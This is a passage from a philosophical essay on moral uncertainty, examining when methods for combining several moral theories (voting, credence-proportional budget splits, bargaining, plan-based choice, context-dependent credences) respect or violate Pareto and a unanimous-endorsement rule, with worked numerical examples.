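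One can still apply the structure of Sen's example to theories. Suppose a designer gives each of two theories authority over one pair of options, and their rankings match those of the prude and the lewd person. Each theory uses its authority to exclude one option, and Pareto across theories excludes the third. If the designer replaces Pareto with the unanimous-endorsement rule, "the lewd person reads" remains, because the theories have different favourites and so the rule excludes nothing. Dividing authority in this way can never exclude a unanimous favourite, since a theory excludes an option only when it ranks another above it.

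### Levelling down

According to Tungodden (2003), in *The value of equality*, some egalitarian philosophers have argued that we should reject welfare Pareto on egalitarian grounds. The usual test case is levelling down, which means making the better-off worse off without benefiting anyone. For example, if one person's welfare is 10 and another's is 5, reducing the first to 5 removes the inequality.

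Whether an egalitarian must favour levelling down depends on how much equality matters to her. Suppose she scores an outcome by adding up well-being and subtracting *k* times the gap between the two people. The unequal outcome scores 15 − 5*k* and the equal one scores 10, so levelling down is better overall only if *k* is greater than 1. If *k* is 0.5, she thinks levelling down is better in one respect but worse overall, and her theory does not violate welfare Pareto here. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse-off but doesn't care about the gap as such, sees nothing good in levelling down.

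If an agent considered only two egalitarian theories, with *k* = 2 and *k* = 3, both would rank (5, 5) above (10, 5), and the rule would require levelling down. I think this is an objection to considering only those two theories rather than to the rule. If the agent also considered a prioritarian theory, the rule would give no recommendation.

The dispute also shows how theories differ from people. If (10, 5) and (5, 5) are the scores of two options on two moral theories, there is no reason to choose (5, 5) just to make the scores equal. Theories have no interests, so they have no claim to equal treatment, as people may. An egalitarian can therefore reject the Pareto principle for people's welfare and still accept it for moral theories.

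### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

Sen and the egalitarians use particular values to argue against welfare Pareto. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, argue in the opposite direction, against non-welfarist methods in general. They consider any method that assigns a number to every complete description of the world. If the number depends on anything besides people's utilities, and the method satisfies a continuity condition, it will sometimes rate one situation above another even though everyone strictly prefers the other.

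The proof is short. If a method is not welfarist, it must rate some two situations differently even though each person has the same utility in both. Take the situation with the lower rating and give everyone slightly more of some good that they all want. Because the method is continuous, a small enough increase changes the rating only slightly, so this situation is still rated lower than the other even though everyone now prefers it.

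In the orchard case, suppose a theory adds up the children's well-being and gives 3 extra points for keeping the promise. Keeping the orchard at (5, 5) scores 13, and selling it at (5, 5) scores 10. If a higher price meant that selling would give (6, 6), selling would still score only 12. The theory violates welfare Pareto because it gives the promise some weight of its own, even though it isn't absolutist and would allow the sale if each child gained more than 1.5.

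Chang, replying to an earlier version of the argument, points out that a theory of fairness can include welfare Pareto and give it priority. Fairness would then determine the ranking only where people's preferences conflict. He describes a procedure that starts from a fairness ranking and revises it wherever it violates Pareto. Suppose the options are to keep the promise at (5, 5), sell at (5, 5), or sell at (5.01, 5.01). His procedure ranks the profitable sale first because both children prefer it, keeping the promise second, and the sale that benefits nobody last. The ranking has no cycles and gives the promise some weight, but it isn't continuous, because even a tiny gain for both children moves the sale from last place to first.

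Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that a change of a penny or two should alter the whole basis for judging a policy. Chang answers that there is a conflict of interest for fairness to settle if anyone loses even a penny, but not if everyone gains. This seems right for principles that protect people from one another, but it is less convincing for a promise to a dead woman, because the promise was never meant to settle a conflict between her children.

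Chang has another reply, which doesn't depend on continuity. Kaplow and Shavell count moral preferences as part of a person's utility. If at least one person prefers the fair outcome in every such choice, the unfair one is never better for everybody and the conflict never arises. For example, if the daughter cared enough about her mother's wishes to prefer keeping the promise, the sale would no longer be a Pareto improvement.

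Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) published a comment on the 2001 article. According to Kaplow and Shavell's (2004) reply, they accept the result for a society with one fixed set of utility functions. They object that social choice theorists usually also require a welfarist method to treat utilities in the same way across all societies, whatever people's utility functions are. Extending the result that far requires further assumptions, such as transitivity and independence. Kaplow and Shavell agree but consider this irrelevant to their purpose, since principles such as making the punishment fit the crime already use information other than utility within a single society.

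For an agent that consults several theories, the theorem means that each continuous non-welfarist theory will violate welfare Pareto in some cases, though not necessarily the same ones. One theory may allow everyone to be made worse off in order to keep a promise, and another in order to impose a fitting punishment. The unanimous-endorsement rule requires an option that is worse for everyone only if every theory ranks that option first. A single theory that satisfies weak welfare Pareto is enough to prevent this, much as one fair-minded person is enough in Chang's reply.

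The proof itself can be more troublesome when theories replace people. Suppose a designer gives a robot two theories with equal credence and a common unit, but adds 2 points to the expected choiceworthiness of any legal option. A legal option worth 5 on both theories then scores 7, and an illegal one worth 6 on both scores 6. The robot chooses the legal option although both theories rank the illegal one higher. If these are the only two options, it has violated the unanimous-endorsement rule as well as Pareto across theories. The designer could avoid this by excluding illegal options from the choice, or by adding a theory that gives the law moral weight, though the theories might then no longer agree.

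## Decision methods that respect unanimity but violate Pareto

The bonus for legality made the robot reject an option that both of its theories ranked first. Other methods never do this, but they can choose a dominated option when the theories have different favourites. This can happen with majority votes between pairs of options, with budgets divided in proportion to credence, and with plans that cover several choices. How much it matters depends on what one would have to give up to prevent it.

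### Voting on options two at a time

Suppose three theories have equal credence and rank four options as follows, from best to worst:

- T1: *x*, *y*, *b*, *a*
- T2: *a*, *x*, *y*, *b*
- T3: *b*, *a*, *x*, *y*

A program compares the options two at a time, counting each theory as one vote for whichever option it ranks higher. The loser drops out and the winner meets the next option on the list. If the list runs *x*, *a*, *b*, *y*, there are three rounds:

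1. *a* beats *x* by two votes to one, because T2 and T3 rank it higher.
2. *b* beats *a*, because T1 and T3 rank it higher.
3. *y* beats *b*, because T1 and T2 rank it higher.

The program chooses *y*, although all three theories rank *x* above *y*. It never compares the two, because *x* drops out before *y* enters.

A unanimous favourite can't drop out like this, because it wins every vote by three to none from when it enters until the list ends. The method also satisfies the broad reading, provided that a theory counts for neither side when it ranks two options equally. If an option that is best or tied for best on every theory meets one that isn't, at least one theory ranks the first higher and none ranks it lower, so the first wins. Once such an option has entered, the current winner is therefore always best or tied for best on every theory.

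If votes are weighted by credence, *y* still wins when the credences are unequal, as long as every theory has less than half. A theory with more than half would win every vote, and the program would choose that theory's favourite, which no other option can dominate.

Social choice theorists have known about this problem for decades. In *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, Felsenthal (2010) examines 17 procedures for electing one candidate, including this one, which he calls "successive elimination". He notes that parliaments commonly use it to choose between versions of a bill. If one candidate would beat each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote, the procedure elects that candidate, so it always elects a unanimous favourite. But it is one of only three procedures on his list that can elect a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same other candidate.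 Felsenthal calls this the Pareto paradox and credits it to Fishburn's *Paradoxes of voting* (1974).

The paradox can occur only with at least four options. Since every theory ranks *x* above *y*, any majority that ranks *y* above some option also ranks *x* above it. So *x* can lose only to an option that *y* could not have beaten, and a fourth option has to eliminate that option before *y* is considered. With three theories and four options in a fixed order, only 12 of the 24³ = 13,824 possible combinations of strict rankings produce a dominated winner. If all combinations were equally likely, this would happen about once in 1,150 choices. Fishburn ran computer simulations of several voting paradoxes and likewise concluded that the more extreme forms were very unlikely in practice.

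Felsenthal counts electing a dominated candidate as a "cardinal sin" and reports wide agreement that it should disqualify a procedure, however rare it is. Random rankings may also be a poor guide to how often it happens if somebody chooses the order of the list. The four options can be listed in twelve orders, ignoring which of the first two comes first. With the three rankings above, *x* wins in four of these, *a* in four, *b* in three and *y* in one, so whoever writes the list can choose the winner. Accurate Democracy's *Different uses for voting* gives a similar example from Phillip Straffin, in which any of four options can win, including one that every voter ranks below the same alternative.

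In *Computational Criteria for Voting Systems*, Campbell (1977) added computational criteria to the usual normative ones. Using the criteria he considered most important, he judged majority rule with successive elimination to be the best method of collective decision, while acknowledging that it violates Pareto. No method could satisfy both Pareto and all of these criteria, and he argued against dropping one of them to include Pareto.

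Successive elimination does need less computation, with only 999 comparisons for 1,000 options, whereas comparing every pair would take 499,500. Copeland's method, one of the two that Felsenthal likes best, compares every pair and gives each option a point for every other option it beats. In the example, *x* and *a* get two points each, and *b* and *y* get one each. Copeland's method can never choose a dominated option, because if *x* dominates *y*, then *x* beats *y* and everything that *y* beats, so *x* scores higher.

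Another repair takes less computation. After the last round, the program can go through the list once more and switch whenever it finds an option that every theory ranks above its current choice. In the example, it would switch from *y* to *x*. This adds at most another 999 comparisons and removes the Pareto failure, because no option can dominate the final choice. The order of the list would still affect the outcome. Campbell's trade-off may be reasonable in a legislature, where people have to hold a vote for each comparison, but the Pareto failure is a defect in a program that already has the rankings.

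Another solution is to look ahead. *Sequential pairwise voting* (Osborne 2025) shows that successive elimination never leads to a dominated outcome in equilibrium when voters foresee how later votes will go. A program could vote as such voters would by working backwards from the last round. *b* would lose to *y* in that round, so the vote between *a* and *b* is in effect a choice between *a* and *y*. T3 ranks *b* above *a* and *a* above *y*, so the program should count T3's vote for *a*. With this correction, *a* wins all three rounds.

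Looking ahead helps less when voters decide separate issues one at a time. According to *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue*, even perfectly rational voters can then end up with an outcome that almost every alternative dominates. They would still choose a unanimous favourite, however. They would all vote for it on the last issue if it were still available and, foreseeing this, would all vote to keep it available on every earlier issue.

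### Splitting a budget by credence

An agent with money to divide can give each theory's favourite charity a share proportional to its credence in that theory. Suppose it has 100 units and equal credence in two theories. Each theory values its own favourite at 1 per unit and the other theory's at 0, and both value a third charity at 0.8 per unit.

| Use of the 100 units | Value on T1 | Value on T2 |
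|---|---|---|
| All to T1's charity | 100 | 0 |
| All to T2's charity | 0 | 100 |
| Half to each | 50 | 50 |
| All to the shared charity | 80 | 80 |

The even split is worth 50 on each theory and the shared charity is worth 80, so the shared charity dominates the split, although neither theory ranks it first. If both theories had the same favourite charity, it would receive both shares, so splitting respects a unanimous favourite.

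The failure also occurs when credences are unequal. Moving one unit from each theory's charity to the shared one subtracts 1 and adds 1.6 on each theory, for a net gain of 0.6. With credences of 90% and 10%, the split is worth 90 on T1 and 10 on T2, and moving ten units from each charity raises these values to 96 and 16. Such transfers improve the result on both theories whenever the shared charity is worth more than 0.5 per unit on each.

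Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, call this way of dividing resources "Proportionality". They find it attractive for a donor who cannot decide between deworming pills for distant children and soup kitchens nearby. They also note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in a similar way. Their main example is Open Philanthropy, which calls its approach "worldview diversification".

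Maximising expected choiceworthiness rarely recommends such a split. In one calculation, the donor has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming is worth five times as much as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the ratio is reversed. If the theories share a unit, each percentage point of her fortune that she moves to deworming increases expected choiceworthiness by 0.8, so under this rule she should give everything to deworming, even though her credences are not far from equal.

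Kaczmarek and colleagues are sympathetic to Proportionality but don't follow it everywhere. They describe a donor with equal credence in total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, on which creating people is seriously wrong. Her best option is a fertility programme under total utilitarianism and a contraception programme under anti-natalism. If she funds both equally, the effects cancel out. Bed nets against malaria are good under both theories, though less good than the best option under each. In the model Kaczmarek and colleagues use, the split is worth 0 on each theory and the bed nets are worth 3. They conclude that she should give everything to the bed nets.

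### Bargaining from the proportional split

To get this result, Kaczmarek and colleagues propose Moral Marketplace Theory. Each theory has an imagined representative, who owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. Representatives can spend their shares as they like, or make a contract with one another if both gain from it. If they make no contract, the result is the proportional split, which is therefore their disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider other disagreement points, such as the worst available result according to each theory.

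When several contracts would benefit everyone, the representatives choose the one with the largest product of gains. In the example with 100 units and equal credences, giving everything to the shared charity yields a gain of 30 on each theory, for a product of 900. Giving 10 units to T1's charity and 90 to the shared one would be worth 82 on T1 and 72 on T2, so the gains would be 32 and 22, for a product of 704.

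With credences of 90% and 10%, the best contract gives 68.75 units to T1's charity, 31.25 to the shared charity and nothing to T2's. This is worth 93.75 on T1 and 25 on T2, compared with 90 and 10 under the split. The theory with more credence still has much more influence, because its representative would spend most of the money if the talks failed.

This removes most of the case for a dominated split. A contract can only improve on what each representative could secure alone, so the split is hard to defend as fair to each theory. And since theories have no interests, an agent seems to have little reason to insist on equal or proportional shares when every theory ranks the result lower.

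A better defence is that splitting needs very little information. The agent only has to know which charity each theory ranks first, whereas finding a good contract also requires knowing how much each theory values the alternatives. If both theories valued the shared charity at 0.4 per unit instead of 0.8, they would still rank the three charities in the same order, but the shared charity would be worth only 40 on each theory, less than the split. An agent that knew only the rankings could not tell the two situations apart. It may be acceptable for such an agent to choose a dominated split occasionally, but once it knows the values, it has no reason to keep splitting.

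Kaczmarek and colleagues also deliberately accept one kind of Pareto failure. In their example, George has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car, and a malaria charity asks him for the money. He has most credence in a common-sense theory that permits him to keep or donate it, and some in Peter Singer's utilitarianism, on which he should donate it. Kaczmarek and colleagues treat the common-sense representative as indifferent between the two uses, so George may donate everything, or donate only the share that matches his credence in utilitarianism and spend the rest on the car.

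If the common-sense theory ranks the two uses equally, strong Pareto across theories requires George to donate everything, and so does the broad reading of the unanimous-endorsement rule. Kaczmarek and colleagues' bargaining formula doesn't settle the matter, because the common-sense representative gains nothing from any contract and the product of gains is always zero. They choose to allow both uses because they don't want a small credence in a demanding theory to take over George's life, the same worry that Sue's $30,000 raised. Allowing both violates strong Pareto and the broad reading in order to preserve some moral freedom. It doesn't violate weak Pareto or the strict reading, since the common-sense theory has no strict preference between the two uses.

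Some choices don't involve anything divisible. In another of their cases, ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another, and both shafts are flooding. The agent can block either shaft, which saves the animals inside and drowns the others. Leaving both open saves some of each. Partly blocking both, which is what a literal division of the bricks would require, kills every animal. One theory counts all the animals equally and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe:

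| Action | Animals count equally | Canaries count for a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Leave both open | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each representative a lottery ticket instead of a share of the bricks. With equal credence in the two theories, the lottery is a coin toss between their favourite options, which has an expected value of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Leaving both shafts open is worth 16 and 8, so both representatives would agree in advance to do that instead. Unless they make such a contract, the coin toss violates Pareto in this case. It still respects unanimity, because if both representatives had the same favourite, both tickets would lead to that option.

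Bargaining can still go wrong if the agent divides its life into too many separate decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. One of her theories slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours spending the money on extinction risk. The other slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes the killing. If the representatives bargain over both decisions together, she lets the two die and spends the money on extinction risk, so each theory prevails on the decision to which it assigns higher stakes.

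If the two theories bargain over each decision separately, they have nothing to trade. Kaczmarek and colleagues accept that any of the four combinations could then be permissible, including killing the one and helping the homeless, which both theories rank below the joint bargain. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore propose that an agent should bargain over whatever plans it can decide on now. Jenny can easily consider both of her decisions at once, though nobody can plan a whole lifetime. Their proposal doesn't cover what happens if the agent's credences change before it has carried out the plan.

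### Plans that are worse on every theory

Gustafsson uses such a change against My Favourite Theory. In his Case Two, an agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories. She is about to learn of a new argument, which will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6 and lower her credence in the other to 0.4. She thinks it equally likely to favour either theory. Once she knows, she will face one of two choices:

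| If the argument favours | Going up is worth | Going down is worth |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 5 on T1, 1 on T2 | 4 on both |
| T2 | 1 on T1, 5 on T2 | 4 on both |

The first row is the choice between up and down for which My Favourite Theory and maximising expected choiceworthiness gave different results, and the second is its mirror image. Under My Favourite Theory, she goes up in both cases, because each time up is best according to the theory that has just become her favourite.

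To evaluate her plans, she needs to know how likely each row is if a given theory is true. The probability that T1 is true and the argument favours it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Dividing this by her initial credence in T1, 0.5, gives 0.6. So if T1 is true, there is a 60% chance that she will face the first row and a 40% chance that she will face the second. On T1, always going up is therefore worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The same calculation for all four plans gives:

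| Choice if T1 is favoured | Choice if T2 is favoured | Expected value on T1 | Expected value on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Up | Down | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Down | Up | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Down | Down | 4 | 4 |

On both theories, always going down is better than always going up. By following My Favourite Theory, the agent carries out a plan she knows to be worse whichever theory is true. Gustafsson concludes that the agent should reject the method.

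The unanimous-endorsement rule gives no recommendation here because, in the table, T1 ranks "up, then down" first and T2 ranks "down, then up" first. My Favourite Theory never rejects a plan that both theories rank first. Each step of such a plan would be the best available on both theories when the agent reached it, so she would take that step whichever theory was her favourite.

Using a probability of 0.5 for each row wouldn't rescue My Favourite Theory, since always going up would then be worth 3 on each theory and always going down would still be worth 4. One might argue for using 0.5 because supposing a theory to be true doesn't make an argument for it any more likely to appear. Gustafsson rejects this way of calculating because it would also condemn maximising expected choiceworthiness in cases where the theories clearly share a unit.

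The stakes in Case Two also depend, oddly, on which theory the new argument favours, so Gustafsson gives a second version in which a separate chance event determines them. Whatever the agent learns, there is a 50% chance that going up will be worth 7 on T1 and 1 on T2, and a 50% chance that these values will be reversed. Going down is always worth 6 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, she goes up whenever her current favourite is the theory that assigns the 7. Compared with going down, this plan gains 1 on T1 with probability 0.3 and loses 5 with probability 0.2, so it is worth 6 + 0.3 − 1 = 5.3. It is also worth 5.3 on T2, so both theories rank it below always going down.

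### Why other methods follow the same plan

My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and normalisation also lead the agent to go up both times in Case Two. When two theories disagree about two options, My Favourite Option and the Borda rule select the option that is better according to the theory with more credence.

Normalisation rescales each theory's values before averaging them. One version makes the gap between the best and worst available options the same on every theory. In the first row of Case Two, the gap is 1 on T1 and 3 on T2, so one unit on T1 counts as much as three units on T2. In the second row the gaps are reversed, so one unit on T2 counts as much as three on T1. After rescaling, going up has an expected value of 0.6 in each row and going down has 0.4. Another version equalises the variance of the values instead of the gap, but with only two options it leads to the same choices.

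Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem by keeping the same exchange rate between the theories throughout. If the numbers in the table share a unit, the agent always goes down. If a unit on T2 is worth only a tenth of a unit on T1, she goes up in the first row and down in the second. Although T2 ranks this plan last of the four, T1 ranks it first, so no plan dominates it.

Gustafsson suggests that maximising expected choiceworthiness may still be the best approach, because even an arbitrary exchange rate between theories keeps an agent's choices consistent over time if it stays constant. He also leaves open the possibility that rationality requires certainty about morality, which would remove the problem but wouldn't tell an uncertain agent which theory to believe.

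Gustafsson's argument applies to more than the methods he lists. Without comparing units across theories, one can say only that two theories disagree in the first row and that one of them has slightly more credence. That makes it hard to justify going down. By symmetry, the agent should also go up in the second row, so she follows the dominated plan. The argument assumes what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that a choice should not depend on options the agent can no longer reach.

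So the failure is harder to repair here than in the voting and budget examples. To avoid it, an agent has to compare units across theories or let unreachable options affect her choices. Someone who finds both unacceptable could accept the dominated plan instead, but the loss is substantial. In Case Two, it is 0.6 on each theory, a third of the difference between that theory's best and worst plans. The loss is even larger when the new argument is weaker. If the argument moved the agent's credence only from 0.5 to 0.51, always going up would be worth 3.04, because she would switch theories on evidence that barely distinguished them.

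### Sticking to a plan

A defender of My Favourite Theory could appeal to resolute choice. A resolute agent chooses a plan at the start and keeps to it, even if a later choice looks wrong when she evaluates it on its own. At the start of Case Two, she has equal credence in T1 and T2. Neither theory's top-ranked plan is always going up, so the resolute version of My Favourite Theory forbids that plan. It allows either "up, then down" or "down, then up".

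Gustafsson answers first that the agent would have to ignore moral evidence. If she adopts T1's plan and then learns of an argument that makes T2 her favourite theory, she must still go down, although T2 favours going up. Gustafsson's second answer is that there seems to be no reason why the moment she made the plan should have special authority over her later choices.

The first answer is weaker against a resolute version of the Borda rule. If the agent applies the rule to all four plans at the start, the plan of always going down scores 1, the two mixed plans score 0, and the plan of always going up scores −1. She would therefore go down whatever she learned. She would not have overlooked the new argument, because she took both possibilities into account when she compared the plans. Range normalisation also selects the plan of always going down if she applies it at the start.

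The second answer still applies, and both methods now violate Decision-Tree Separability. After learning of an argument for T1, the agent goes down partly because of what she would have done if the argument had favoured T2. A machine may have a more natural starting point than a person, since its designer can fix a policy before anyone uses it. But the designer's credences then are not especially likely to be right, and a fixed policy cannot allow for moral arguments that nobody foresaw.

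Moral Marketplace Theory requires the same kind of commitment. At the start of Case Two, each representative has a 50% chance of choosing the plan, so without a contract the expected value is 3.7 on each theory. Both representatives would gain by agreeing always to go down, which is worth 4. But after an argument for T1, its representative would do better by going up, which is worth 5. If the agent lets the representatives bargain again then, they have nothing left to trade. On the version that selects the option most likely to win the lottery, the agent goes up after either argument and ends up with the dominated plan.

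## When a failure of Pareto also defeats the weaker rule

When there are only two options, the strict reading is equivalent to weak Pareto, and the broad reading to strong Pareto. A method can therefore violate weak Pareto and still respect unanimity only if the menu has three or more options. Someone who argues that a machine may sometimes violate Pareto should check what the machine does with only two options. The violation that Szabo and Modgil defend is a two-option case.

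### A robot that overrules both of its theories

Szabo and Modgil reasonably assume that how far to trust a moral theory can depend on the circumstances. Utilitarian forecasts are less reliable when a robot has little time or computing power. A rule against vehicles in the park is less reliable when an ambulance has to reach an injured visitor, because whoever wrote the rule did not foresee this. They therefore let the robot adjust its credences on the spot, separately for each action.

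In the example that violates Pareto, FROBO has very little computing power and consults two theories. Act utilitarianism requires calculating the consequences of each action directly. It assigns 1 to going left, to save the insulin, and 0 to going right, to save the patient. Two-level utilitarianism relies on good general rules where they exist and requires calculation only where they don't. Its rule to save lives wherever possible covers the right-hand room, which gets a value of 3. No rule covers the insulin, so the left-hand room's value of 4 comes from calculation. Both theories rank the left-hand room first. FROBO's initial credences are 0.6 in act utilitarianism and 0.4 in the two-level theory.

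FROBO also has a reliability figure for each theory's evaluation of each room. Three of the four evaluations depend on calculation and get 0.1. The fourth, the two-level theory's evaluation of the right-hand room, depends on a rule and gets 1. For each room, FROBO multiplies the credences by these figures and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the left-hand room this gives 0.06 and 0.04, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4, as before. For the right-hand room it gives 0.06 and 0.4, which rescale to about 0.13 and 0.87.

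| | Credence for left | Value of left | Credence for right | Value of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted score | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

FROBO goes right, although both theories rank going left first, so it violates the strict reading of the unanimous-endorsement rule as well as weak Pareto.

Szabo and Modgil prove that any method that meets two conditions sometimes violates weak Pareto. First, whenever one theory's value for *a* is higher than another theory's value for *b*, some assignment of credences ranks *a* above *b* overall. Second, the context can turn the initial credences into any others, separately for each action. The example illustrates the proof. The right-hand room's value on the two-level theory is 3, and the left-hand room's value on act utilitarianism is only 1. A suitable context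 puts nearly all the credence for the right-hand room on the two-level theory and nearly all the credence for the left-hand room on act utilitarianism. The scores then approach 3 and 1, so the right-hand room ranks higher overall even though both theories rank it lower.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness meets the first condition. Multiplying by reliability figures meets the second, and so does a more cautious adjustment that takes the smaller of the credence and the reliability figure and then rescales. With the figures above, FROBO goes left under the cautious adjustment, by 2.5 to 2.4, but the theorem implies that this adjustment will fail in other contexts.

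Szabo and Modgil do not regard the violation as a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. In their example, a simplified account of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, every department admitted women at a higher rate than men, but men had the higher admission rate overall because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into.

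FROBO's numbers fit this pattern. Suppose one department admits 10% of women and no men, and another admits 40% of women and 30% of men. If 60% of the women and 13% of the men apply to the first department, and the rest apply to the second, 22% of the women and 26% of the men get in overall.

The comparison with admissions explains how the reversal happens, but it is a poor argument for going right. To find out whether a department favours men, one looks at that department's own figures, because the combined rate is misleading. FROBO needs to know which room is better, and for that question each theory's own comparison of the rooms corresponds to a department's figures. The cases also differ in that men and women applied to the departments in different proportions, whereas FROBO's choice of room doesn't affect which moral theory is true.

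### The violation depends on a shared zero point

Suppose we subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's values, so that it values the left-hand room at 1 and the right-hand room at 0. It still ranks the rooms in the same order, with the same gap between them. The left-hand room now scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.0 and the right-hand room scores 0, so FROBO goes left. Subtracting 1 would have been enough, giving scores of 1.8 and 1.74.

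If the theory's numbers form only an interval scale, this subtraction changes nothing about the theory, yet it reverses FROBO's choice. Subtracting the same amount from both theories' numbers would not reverse it, because the credences for each room add up to 1 and both rooms would lose the same amount. The choice therefore depends on where one theory's zero lies relative to the other's.

Szabo and Modgil could reply that the numbers carry more information than an interval scale. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, from which they take their framework, explicitly assumes that all the theories share a zero point as well as a unit, with positive numbers for good outcomes and negative numbers for bad ones. On that assumption, subtracting 3 produces a different theory, and the example is consistent. But the assumption is very strong. Finding a common unit for two theories is already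 difficult, and a common zero also requires a fact about whether going right is better according to one theory than going left is according to the other. Many theories only compare the available options with one another and have no natural point that separates good options from bad ones.

A single fixed set of credences can't produce the violation. The left-hand room leads by 1 on each theory, so if FROBO uses the same credences for both rooms, that room's overall score is higher by 1 whatever the credences are. The zero point doesn't matter either, because adding a constant to one theory's values changes both rooms' scores equally.

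Separate credences also affect the comparison. When FROBO turns from the left-hand room to the right-hand one, it moves about 0.47 of its credence from act utilitarianism, which assigns the right-hand room a value of 0, to the two-level theory, which assigns it 3. This shift alone adds about 1.41 to the right-hand room's score, more than the left-hand room's lead of 1, even though neither theory's valuation of the right-hand room has changed.

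The worry about unreliable forecasts is still reasonable, but FROBO can account for it within each theory. Suppose that on both theories the insulin would be worth 4 less if the blockade ended soon, and that a suitably cautious robot thinks there is a 50% chance of this. The expected value of going left then falls by 2, to −1 on act utilitarianism and 2 on the two-level theory. Going right is still worth 0 and 3, so both theories now rank it first and FROBO goes right, as Szabo and Modgil want.

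### Agreement based on conflicting forecasts

In FROBO's case, the theories agree but the method does not follow them. A different problem arises when the theories agree only because their predictions differ. Both Pareto and the unanimous-endorsement rule then require the agent to follow the theories, but it is doubtful that the agent should.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) describes a poor country whose people are deciding whether they want a bridge to a richer, fast-modernising neighbour. Some expect the bridge to bring in so many products, people and techniques that the old way of life will disappear, which they would welcome. The others value that way of life and expect it to survive, because they think their country is too small to interest foreign businesses and that the bridge will only add a little convenience. Everyone therefore wants the bridge, but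 for conflicting reasons. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it carries no weight.

To apply this to moral theories, suppose a program advises the organisation that would pay for the bridge. On a progress theory, the bridge is worth 1 if it ends the old way of life and −1 if it makes that life more comfortable and so helps it survive. On a heritage theory, these values are reversed, and not building is worth 0 on both. Each theory comes with its own forecasting model. The chance that the old way of life disappears is 0.8 on the progress theory's model and 0.2 on the heritage theory's. The bridge is therefore worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 on each theory, and the rule requires the organisation to build it.

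No shared forecast would lead both theories to endorse the bridge. If the chance of disappearance is *p*, the bridge is worth 2*p* − 1 on the progress theory and 1 − 2*p* on the heritage theory. Each value is the negative of the other, so they can't both be positive.

This undermines the argument from certainty, which treats the true theory's endorsement as settling the matter. The progress theory could be right about values while its forecasting model is wrong about the bridge. There are four combinations to consider:

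| Correct values | Correct chance that the old way of life disappears | Worth of the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Progress | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Heritage | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Heritage | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The program has checked only the first and last rows. In the other two, building the bridge is a mistake.

Even if the forecasts were as close as 0.51 and 0.49, the bridge would still be worth 0.02 on each theory. Mongin shows that in the standard model of choice under uncertainty, spurious unanimity can arise whenever two people's probabilities differ at all and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

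He defines spurious unanimity broadly, as any agreement between people whose reasons differ. On that definition, the care robot's theories agree spuriously about calling the nurse, because one theory's reason is the patient's health and another's is that she should not be deceived. He also considers a restricted principle on which unanimity counts only when people agree about both probabilities and values. This would be too strict for moral theories, because the rule is meant to find options that theories endorse despite their different values. If the theories share a forecast, their different values do no harm, because calling the nurse is best whichever theory is true, and there are no further combinations of forecast and values in which it goes wrong.

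Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, propose a restriction that suits moral theories better. They describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and being killed at −5, so each will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than five in six. Each thinks his own chance is at least 85%. They can't both be right, and Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the men's agreement gives society no reason to favour the duel, though they don't claim that society should stop it.

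They therefore apply their Pareto condition only to options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that society satisfies this condition exactly when its values are a weighted sum of the individuals' values and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. With equal weights, the duel is worth 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins, so society would reject it. According to a theorem that Mongin describes, a society that follows standard decision theory can satisfy unrestricted weak Pareto only if one individual is a dictator over its values or its probabilities, and it cannot satisfy unrestricted strong Pareto.

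Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest a more lenient test, in which a unanimous preference counts if everyone could have had it under some shared belief. The duel and the bridge both fail this test. But if the bridge were worth 2 instead of 1 on each theory when the outcome was good by that theory, it would pass, because a shared forecast of 0.5 would make it worth 0.5 on both. Passing is still not enough for an agent that has its own forecast. If that forecast were 0.8, the bridge would be worth 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 on the heritage theory, so the agent should check whether the theories agree when its own forecast is applied to both.

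It is sometimes right to use different forecasts for different theories. In Podgorski's kind of case, the handbook linked the care robot's beliefs about the nurse to its beliefs about which theory was true. If the organisation believed the old way of life had a 0.8 chance of disappearing given that the progress theory was true, and a 0.2 chance given that the heritage theory was, the middle two rows of the table would no longer apply and the unanimity would be genuine. The unanimity is spurious when the forecasts are competing answers to the same question.

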